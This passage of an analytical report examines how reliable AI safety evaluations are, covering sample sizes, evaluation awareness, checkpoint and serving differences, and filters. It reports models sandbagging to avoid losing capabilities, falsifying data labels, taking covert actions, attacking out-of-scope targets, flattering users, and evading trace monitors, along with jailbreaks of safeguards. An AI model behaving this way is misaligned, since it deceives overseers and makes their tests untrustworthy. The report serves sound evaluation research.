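These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. But ten attempts, a common number for long hacking tests, rule out very little. GPT-5.5's results on UK AISI's 32-step network intrusion show how much results from such small samples can vary. OpenAI's system card for the model reported 1 success in 10 attempts, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 in 10, and UK AISI later gave 3 in 10. The conditions may have differed, but chance alone could explain the gap. After 1 success in 10, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

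The formulas hold only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is seldom true. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts according to its system card (the institute published 71.4%). Given five attempts, it solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once. If every attempt had had an independent 66.7% chance, it would have solved 99.6%. Some tasks were evidently much harder for it than others, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will usually fail on the hundredth attempt too. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker most when the model fails through bad luck, such as trying the wrong approach first.

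The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a test by Apollo Research, a rate of 0.17%. If Apollo had made only 100 runs, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also made 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is probably below 0.015%, but only for that prompt and that task.

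### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

The discussion so far assumes that the model is trying to do well, but a model might also sandbag, or fail on purpose. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier, though a model can recognize a test and still do its best.

Sandbagging makes capability tests misleading, because a dangerous model can look weak. Evaluation awareness mainly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave, which is why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. If a model is honest only when it recognises a test, its measured rate of deception will be misleadingly low.

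In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, underperforming in tests to avoid having capabilities removed so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Its deceptive behaviour varied significantly with how strongly the system prompt stated the goal.

Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead its developer to make it unlearn the tested ability or to block its deployment. In one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, and Apollo also ran a control without that incentive. If the model did much worse with the incentive, it would almost certainly be sandbagging, since its control score showed that it knew the answers.

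OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both variants of one question-and-answer test and 99.6% on the task that gave it an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag (deliberately underperform) on any test of this kind.

On the second task, the reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% in the control condition. In some traces, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model may have answered honestly because it had worked out what Apollo was looking for.

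The result is still somewhat reassuring. In about 48% of the samples with the incentive, the model showed no such awareness. If the 99.6% accuracy covers the same samples, the model answered at least 99% of the questions in this group correctly, even if all its wrong answers were there. It therefore did not sandbag when it gave no sign of suspecting a test, though it may have suspected one without writing so.

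### Apollo's figures for later models

Apollo has since reported awareness rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The rates are easy to misread because each covers a different set of samples. The table takes its figures from the system cards for GPT-5.5 and Astra and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Samples with voiced awareness | Which samples | GPT-5.5 in the same comparison |
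|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.1% | All samples in Apollo's assessment | |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | One sandbagging task, only with the incentive to do badly | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | Samples in Apollo's assessment of Sol | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | Samples at the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | Samples at maximum reasoning effort | Not reported |

The table suggests that Sol voiced awareness less often than GPT-5.5 in one comparison and that Astra voiced it more often than GPT-5.5 in another. It does not show that awareness rose from 16% in Sol to 41.1% in Astra, because GPT-5.5's own overall rate was 22.1%, 43% or 27.7%, depending on the comparison. Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol directly because it had no access to Sol's reasoning traces at that point. UK AISI ran its own tests of whether Sol would sabotage safety research and found awareness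 in only 3.2% of cases in one test and 9% in another.

Apollo pointed out that Sol's lower rate could mean the model is less aware of tests, or just that it reveals its awareness less. Sol was also often wrong about what a test was for, and completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70% of the samples from one sandbagging test. In a separate test that gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop.

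A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has identified them as fake, the exercise overstates the danger. UK AISI does not yet know how much Astra's suspicion affected the result. It also warns against relying on a model's claim that its environment is simulated, because in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before they attacked.

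One way to reduce the problem is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models and had Astra and Sol redo the last step, with other software simulating the tools. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases and Sol in 2.8%, both far below Astra's rates in Apollo's tests. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, although unvoiced awareness still could.

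### What reasoning traces and model internals add

Without the reasoning traces, readers would know only that GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% and would have no idea that half the samples were in doubt.

Evaluators learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning traces. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, meaning that it misrepresented or concealed something important. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a count of how often models mention tests, because it shows that awareness of being tested changed o3's behaviour. In the first comparison, a test that ignored this awareness would have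 missed nearly half of the covert actions.

Access to a model's activations can reveal awareness of being tested that never appears in its reasoning. Anthropic trained probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in activations, on contrasting sets of prompts. Using these probes and a tool that turns activations into text, it found unvoiced awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for voiced awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

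There are good reasons to doubt both methods. Traces are useful only if the model has to write down its important reasoning, and models need to do this less and less. UK AISI estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found that Astra's traces are shorter and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its traces. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to sandbag and hide the fact, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing so. These tests are not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to.

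Probes have weaknesses too. A probe trained to detect awareness might partly respond to something that often goes with it, such as an unusual or artificial-sounding prompt. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb the model's other behaviour, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. Apollo Research argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than what a model writes. This is plausible, but developers could still weaken the signal by training against a probe.

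Apollo thinks evaluators without deeper access to a model should assume that it is always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects results. This is reasonable for tests of deception but goes too far for many tests of capability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. Apollo also wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, including versions of the model with awareness suppressed. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the case for it is strong because outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiments on its own models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, without that access.

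## Does a result hold for later versions of the model?

An evaluator who has dealt with refusals, token limits and sandbagging has a sound result for one checkpoint. The developer may release a different checkpoint, and may replace that one within weeks. Whether the result still applies depends on what changed between checkpoints, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of the changes.

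### From early checkpoint to released model

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Some of this training improves the model's skills, and some teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, which can make it refuse harmless ones too. Developers can also merge several variants by averaging their weights, which produces a new model even if evaluators tested every variant.

If a model gets more skills training after an early test, the test usually understates what the released model can do. Behaviours can become more or less common. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI measured how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. On some sets of tests, the rate fell significantly as training went on. An evaluator with an early checkpoint would have seen more of this reasoning on those tests than the released model shows.

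According to miclchen, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The red-teamers for GPT-4o worked on snapshots from various stages of training. They continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the launch.

An evaluator who tests through an API sees only the model's name and its answers. The developer may describe the checkpoint as near-final or representative, but the evaluator cannot compare its weights with those of the released model. Rerunning the tests after release is of limited help, because the public version has filters and the evaluator may have lost access to the version without guardrails. A different score therefore does not show that the weights have changed.

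Even developers do not always test exactly what they release. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final checkpoints. It justified this by saying it had done no new training after those checkpoints that was designed to improve hacking ability. That is a decent reason, though training meant for one purpose can affect other abilities.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

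The August update to GPT-5.6 is a good test of how far results carry over. On August 6, four weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna (the family's fastest and cheapest model) into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new Sol as tuned for everyday chats, with more focused answers and fewer factual errors. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The new versions have the same names as the old ones, and OpenAI's system card distinguishes them by month.

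A model's name doesn't identify its version or the settings used in a test, so results are easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's 32-step network intrusion in 7 of 10 attempts, but anyone who opened Sol in ChatGPT a month later was using a different model. OpenAI's own scores also differ between its July and August cards. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinical use, Sol fell from 60.5 to 54.0 and Luna from 55.7 to 44.1. Part of the drop may come from the settings, since OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning.

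The table compares what OpenAI reported for Sol in July with what it reported in *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the system card for the new versions.

| Evidence | July Sol | August Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Outside biology tests | SecureBio | None reported |
| Outside hacking tests | Irregular, UK AISI | None reported |
| Outside tests of autonomy, deception and sabotage | METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI | None reported |
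| Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting | 3 above the warning threshold | 3 above the warning threshold |
| Picking out proteins that bind (threshold 30%) | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA sequences (threshold 90%) | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Predicting how well virus shells package (threshold 0.600) | 0.529 | Not run |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 96.7% | 97.06% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in hardened real software | No functional full exploit | No result reported |
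| AI self-improvement | Five tests | Not run |
| Share of high-risk test cases that the monitors caught | Biology 94.8%, hacking 80.6% | No new figures |

OpenAI gave a reason for each test it skipped. It uses three biology tests to help decide whether a model has reached "Critical", its highest danger level, and goes by the majority result. Two had already come out below their thresholds, so the virus-shell test could not change the outcome. That reason is sound for this decision, but the virus-shell test was the one on which July Sol had come closest to the threshold. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the new Sol had similar capabilities to the old one "across several intelligence evaluations". It does not name those evaluations, so this reason is harder for a reader to check.

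The case for Luna relies on more inference. The July card reports no outside test of Luna's capabilities. OpenAI concluded that July Luna was below Critical in hacking because Sol, a stronger model, was below it. In August, it concluded that the new Luna was below Critical because its measured abilities resembled the old Luna's. It also reported scores on Critical-level biology tests only for Sol. Each step is plausible, since a smaller model seldom outdoes a larger one from the same family on the hardest tasks. But Luna became the default for ChatGPT's free users, so it may well be the most widely used version, even though it has the least direct evidence.

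One of the safeguards may also depend on the version. In July, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read Sol's activations and can pause an answer that looks dangerous. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI reports that the August versions use the safeguards it developed for the previous ones, and refers readers to the July card for the monitors' performance. It does not say whether it retuned the classifiers for the new weights. A small update might hardly affect them, but OpenAI could have settled this by publishing new figures.

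The evidence that the capability results still hold for August Sol is fairly convincing. Scores on the repeated tests barely changed, and the drop on the DNA test is well within sampling error for 550 tasks. OpenAI also treated both models as "High" risk, the level below Critical, in biology and hacking, and kept the corresponding safeguards. The evidence is much weaker for behaviour. UK AISI, Apollo and METR tested how July Sol acted when it could deceive, sabotage or cheat, and a biology score cannot show that August Sol would act the same way. OpenAI reported no new tests of its own for deception or sabotage either. The lack of new behaviour tests probably matters less in ordinary chats than it would in Codex, where a model can work unsupervised for a long time. Codex kept the version that outsiders had tested.

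### Do updates really change behaviour?

The August card also contains good evidence that they can. OpenAI ran the same safety tests on the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous everyday model, and on the versions updated in May and June. The table shows the share of responses that broke OpenAI's rules.

| Test | Launch | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% |
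| Sexual content involving minors | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% |

Relying on the launch results in June would have made someone far too pessimistic about self-harm, while relying on the May results would have made them too optimistic about sexual content involving minors. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and left its outside filters off, so users would see different rates. It does not say how many prompts each figure is based on, and the smaller changes may be noise.

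When August Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate on the self-harm test rose again, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI describes this as a statistically significant regression. But it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic, so it released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

A model's behavior can change from one version to the next. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the June version was less willing to answer sensitive questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, but none of them specifically measured flattery.

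Narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. No developer would deliberately release such an update, so the 20% rate is a poor guide to ordinary products. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that training affects only the behaviour it was meant to change.

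### When do companies have to test again?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major changes in how people can use a model (such as significant new features or fine-tuning), and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The condition on incremental updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have increased unexpectedly.

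It is unclear whether this rule covered August Sol. OpenAI already had High-level safeguards for biology and hacking, so the rule applied only if the update had a plausible chance of reaching Critical in one of those areas or High in self-improvement. If it had no such chance, OpenAI tested more than its rules required. But if August Sol counted as a new frontier model, the framework called for the full suite of automated tests before release, and OpenAI skipped some of them. In either case, the framework did not require outside testing. OpenAI brings in third parties when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

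A rule based on elapsed time would not have helped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to deciding every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs an update. Counting from the July card, that decision would have been due in January 2027, five months after the new versions came out. OpenAI can also skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month; GPT-6 Astra came out 28 days after the August update.

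Another rule in the same framework fits the August case better. OpenAI must reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI would still need evidence for such a belief, but it says only that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

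Anthropic used to have more precise triggers for repeating its full assessment. Its October 2024 policy required a new one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A four-week update tuned for chat would probably have met neither condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now built around risk reports, with separate sections on their timing and on external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers an earlier version of these rules. It explains that an independent reviewer must examine a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Neither condition depends on whether the weights have changed since the last outside test.

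None of these rules would clearly have required anyone to repeat the outside tests for August Sol. They mostly depend on gains in capability, but an update can make a model less safe without making it more capable.

### Identifying versions, retesting them and letting conclusions expire

The easiest remedy is to give every version its own public name, such as the model's name and a date. Evaluators and users could then at least tell which version a result describes.

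Identifying a model by name still depends on the developer's honesty and record-keeping. A stricter check would use a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file of weights that changes if even one weight changes. The developer would compute it in front of the evaluator during the test and again at release. If the two strings matched, the weights would be the same.

Computing a hash is easy, but someone also has to confirm that the company's servers are running the hashed file. That takes either special hardware that can attest to what it runs or an inspector with access to the developer's systems. A hash also cannot measure how much a model has changed. Harmless conversions, such as storing the weights in another numerical format, would change the hash as completely as a month of new training. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, and developers who update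 often would produce many mismatches.

Quick regression tests can show whether a change matters. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of prompts and runs it on each new version, which can be largely automatic. Such a test catches large changes much more easily than small ones. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and an update lowers this to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs n prompts for each version:

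n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

A test would need about 8,100 prompts to detect a drop from 95% to 94%. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt usually reduces the number needed, but a short test will still miss small changes, and any test will miss behaviour that its prompts do not cover. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because their prompts did not cover it. Evaluators also have to replace some prompts periodically to avoid contamination.

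Brundage and colleagues go further. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when an important one no longer does. Auditors would use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as API behaviour, review major events such as new releases, and periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture. Under this scheme, Apollo's findings on deception could have expired for Sol in ChatGPT on August 6 while remaining valid for Sol in Codex.

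The main drawback of requiring a new assessment of 20 business days before every update is that it would also delay improvements. GPT-5.5 Instant's June update cut the rate of unsafe messages in the self-harm test from 14.8% to 3.3%, and waiting for an assessment would have kept the worse version in use for another month. It would make more sense to let developers release most updates after a regression test and to mark the affected conclusions as expired until they are reassessed. A full assessment before release would be required only when the test finds a large change or the update adds a dangerous new capability.

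## Does a result hold when the same model is served differently?

A model's score can change even when its weights don't, because users get the model in a serving configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes its answers, from the instructions it receives to the software that runs it. For example, the trade publication R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. In "ultra mode", where Sol hands parts of the work to other agents, it scored 91.9, so switching modes raised the score more than switching from GPT-5.5 to Sol did.

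### Parts of a serving configuration

| Part | What it is | How it can change a result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the conversation | Can make a model more careful or more persistent |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model thinks before answering | More effort usually raises scores on hard tasks |
| Tools | Web search, a command line, specialist software | Some tasks are impossible without them |
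| Context length | How much text the model can take in at once | Long tasks fail when the model loses track of earlier work |
| Refusal training | Training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Can make a capable model look incapable |
| Outside filters | Separate systems that block requests or answers | Can block requests the model would have answered |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the computer uses for each number | Rounding can cause mistakes, especially in long answers |
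| Serving software | The program that runs the model and formats its input and output | A wrong format can break the model's use of tools |
| Hosting provider | The company whose machines run the model | Chooses many of the other settings, sometimes without saying so |

Refusal training is, strictly speaking, part of the weights. It belongs in the table because a developer can swap in a variant without it, so evaluators can treat it as a setting.

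System prompts can affect safety as well as skill. OpenAI used to give its models extra-cautious prompts, in its tests and its products, to stop them overwriting users' files. A company that built its own coding agent on one of those models and left out the prompt might have got a more destructive agent than OpenAI's tests suggested. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without such prompts. It also found that Sol sometimes went beyond what users had asked for, and that prompts emphasising persistence could make this worse.

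A missing system prompt can also make a model look weak. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's platform for comparing language models. The platform at first ran open-weight models without system prompts, while the proprietary models typically came with their own. One model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably.

Reasoning effort has a more predictable effect. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI found that all three GPT-5.6 models improved strongly with more effort. But in a test where agents had to train a small language model, higher effort sometimes led them to optimise too narrowly for the benchmark, which lowered their scores.

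### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before Sol's release, SecureBio tested the launch candidate and a railfree version of it. OpenAI turned off its biology filters throughout.

The two versions differed most on a task about evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies run on orders for custom DNA. The launch candidate refused the task outright. The railfree variant set a new record and succeeded in the large majority of attempts, although SecureBio judged that its approach would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

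| Configuration | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree variant, filters off | What could the model do if every safeguard failed? | Highest score so far on the DNA-screening task |
| Launch candidate, filters off | What does the model refuse without help from filters? | Refused the DNA-screening task and the highest-level planning steps in protein design |
| Sol after its limited release | What does someone with access actually get? | Refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones |

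The 66% comes from BioTIER, SecureBio's own benchmark of refusals, on which the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts. BioTIER covers many subjects, and Sol may refuse more reliably on some than on others, so the 66% is consistent with its outright refusal of the DNA task. In OpenAI's own test, 94.3% of Sol's responses to severe biology prompts were safe even without filters. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI used different prompts and counted any response that kept to its policy as safe, while BioTIER measures refusals.

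SecureBio ran BioTIER after June 26, when OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. The public release came later, and OpenAI may have adjusted the safeguards by then. The 66% result is therefore good evidence about the limited release but weaker evidence about the public one.

Safeguards made much less difference on a more ordinary task, rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. The launch candidate recovered 82% of the published performance and the railfree variant recovered 85%. When OpenAI later reported SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra, it gave a comparison figure of 69% for Sol on this kind of task. The tasks, harness or safeguards may have changed in between, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

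SecureBio also reported results with and without Codex separately. Without it, Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 60% on a molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge. These match the best scores in OpenAI's system card after rounding, so Codex apparently gave Sol no advantage on these tests. This makes sense because answering a question takes less tool use than a long task does, so the choice of harness may still matter for agents.

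Other evaluators have used similar pairs of versions. METR, for example, had both the final checkpoint of Sol and a railfree version, along with a guide from OpenAI on setting up Codex.

### Refusals by the model and by its filters

A refusal by the model and a block by an outside filter look much the same to a user. Evaluators need to count them separately because an attacker might get past one but not the other, and developers can change a filter without changing the model's weights.

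LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates for the legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of those tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. The model might have refused some of the tasks that the filter blocked first, so its refusal rate with the filter off could be higher than 4%.

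When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release with its filters off, the model refused fewer harmful BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 had with its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in normal use.

Leaving refusals out of a capability score can mislead too. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The questions it answered may have been easier, so Opus 4 did not necessarily know more.

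Filters can also change within weeks. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models, then retested four of them on July 2, 2026, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows how many of the 398 dangerous or dual-use prompts each model refused, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
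| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45% | 73.5% |

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from the API, but in July nearly all of them did. Google had evidently added or switched on a filter. Gemini still answered almost all the harmless prompts, so the filter made it safer with little effect on ordinary users. The causes are less clear for GPT-5.5 and Grok. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets the changes as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards, but an outsider cannot rule out that the developers changed the weights.

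OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much filters can matter. The company used automated methods to search for a universal jailbreak and applied the best one to a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. It succeeded on 10.0% with the initial safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. The zero applies only to that attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing of Sol's safeguards, and expected more work to find others.

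### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it, and they do not all run it equally well. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is meant for agents, so it has to call tools reliably. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares Moonshot's own API with other hosts on two measures, using the same 4,000 requests for each.

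The first is whether a host's version calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Moonshot combines precision P (the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made) with recall R (the share of the official API's calls that the host also made):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because the model is partly random, even the official API averaged only 84% when Moonshot ran it repeatedly, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The second measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November.

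| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

A 72% rate of valid calls could ruin a test of an agent. If a task needed ten calls in a row and errors were independent, an agent that couldn't retry would complete all ten only about 4% of the time (0.72^10 ≈ 0.037). An evaluator could easily mistake these failures for a lack of skill. Real agents can often retry, so the effect would usually be smaller.

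A host's record with one model also doesn't reliably predict its record with another. In tests on the same day, 100% of DeepInfra's calls were valid with this version of Kimi K2, but 87% were valid with another version, Kimi K2 Thinking.

Much of the problem lies in the software around the model. Moonshot's API automatically corrects the labels on earlier tool calls, while other hosts may leave them in a form that confuses the model. Moonshot also advises hosts to use software that forces tool calls into the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in making them look unreliable. But it has published its test script and half of the test requests, so the hosts can check its results.

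Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks released with Kimi K2.6. Many of the strange benchmark scores that users had reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own API. It also found widespread differences, which it described as more subtle, between its API and other hosts. The new checks include a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests can miss the damage from low precision. Running all the checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is practical for a host but slow for a daily check.

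### How much precision matters

Hosts can save money by storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a form of quantisation. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% (the abstract gives a gap of 12.5 points, but the detailed results show 9.5). The six 8-bit versions averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the other 13, which were 16-bit, and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. The amount of text each version could use reliably ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens.

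This is fairly good evidence that lower precision hurts difficult reasoning, though the hosts may have differed in other ways as well. Gao and colleagues found no such gap on quick tests of general knowledge, so an evaluator who checked a host with one of these could wrongly conclude that it was fine. They measured only skills, so someone would have to rerun the safety tests to find out whether a quantised model refuses more or less than the original.

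They also developed a way to detect altered versions. They ask each host the same 1,024 prompts and compare the probabilities its model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference version:

fidelity = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

Here D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities and Z is a scaling constant. The 16-bit versions averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit ones 92.1. The paper presents this as a way to catch hosts that lower precision without saying so, but the 8-bit versions it tested carried labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", so the results show that the method works on known cases. An evaluator could use it to check that a public service resembles the model they tested, although it would reveal little about filters that react only to dangerous prompts.

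Asking hosts what precision they use is not enough because, as the software developer Simon Willison points out, a model's performance can be hard to predict even when its precision is known.

Closed models can have serving faults too. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three bugs in its serving systems had made some of Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a longer context window, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders have little chance of diagnosing such a fault because, as *compar:IA* notes, they cannot tell whether an answer from a closed API comes from the model alone or whether the company has also routed or processed it.

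### Choosing among 48 configurations

Suppose a developer offers a model at four levels of reasoning effort and in two products, a chat app and a coding agent. The evaluator can turn the safeguards on or off, and has three harnesses: a plain chat interface, the developer's own coding harness and a custom one. That makes:

4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 configurations

If each of the 48 configurations takes a working day to test, the evaluator needs 48 working days, more than twice the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. There are often more configurations than that. OpenAI, for example, loosens some restrictions for vetted biologists and security researchers and can tighten them for suspicious accounts. With four safeguard settings instead of two, there would be 96.

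The usual solution is to test a few extremes. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound, and ran its safety tests at the lowest effort because that covers the vast majority of use. The evaluator in this example might choose four configurations:

| Effort | Safeguards | Harness | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Off | Custom | Coding agent | Find the most the model can do |
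| Lowest | On | Plain chat | Chat app | Check what most users get |
| Maximum | On | Custom | Coding agent | Attack the safeguards as an expert would |
| Maximum | On | Developer's own | Coding agent | See how the model behaves when working alone |

The score in the first configuration is an upper bound on the scores in the other 47 only if each of its settings is the strongest one whatever the other settings are. More effort and removing the safeguards must never lower the score, and no other harness or product may raise it. If these conditions hold, a model that fails a dangerous task in the first configuration should also fail it in every other one, apart from sampling error.

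These assumptions are reasonable but can fail. More effort sometimes hurts performance, as it did when OpenAI's agents had to train a small model. A railfree variant is a slightly different model, and removing refusals can affect its skills. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work attributes the record scores to "either GPT-5.6 Sol or its railfree version", so the railfree variant was evidently not the best on every test.

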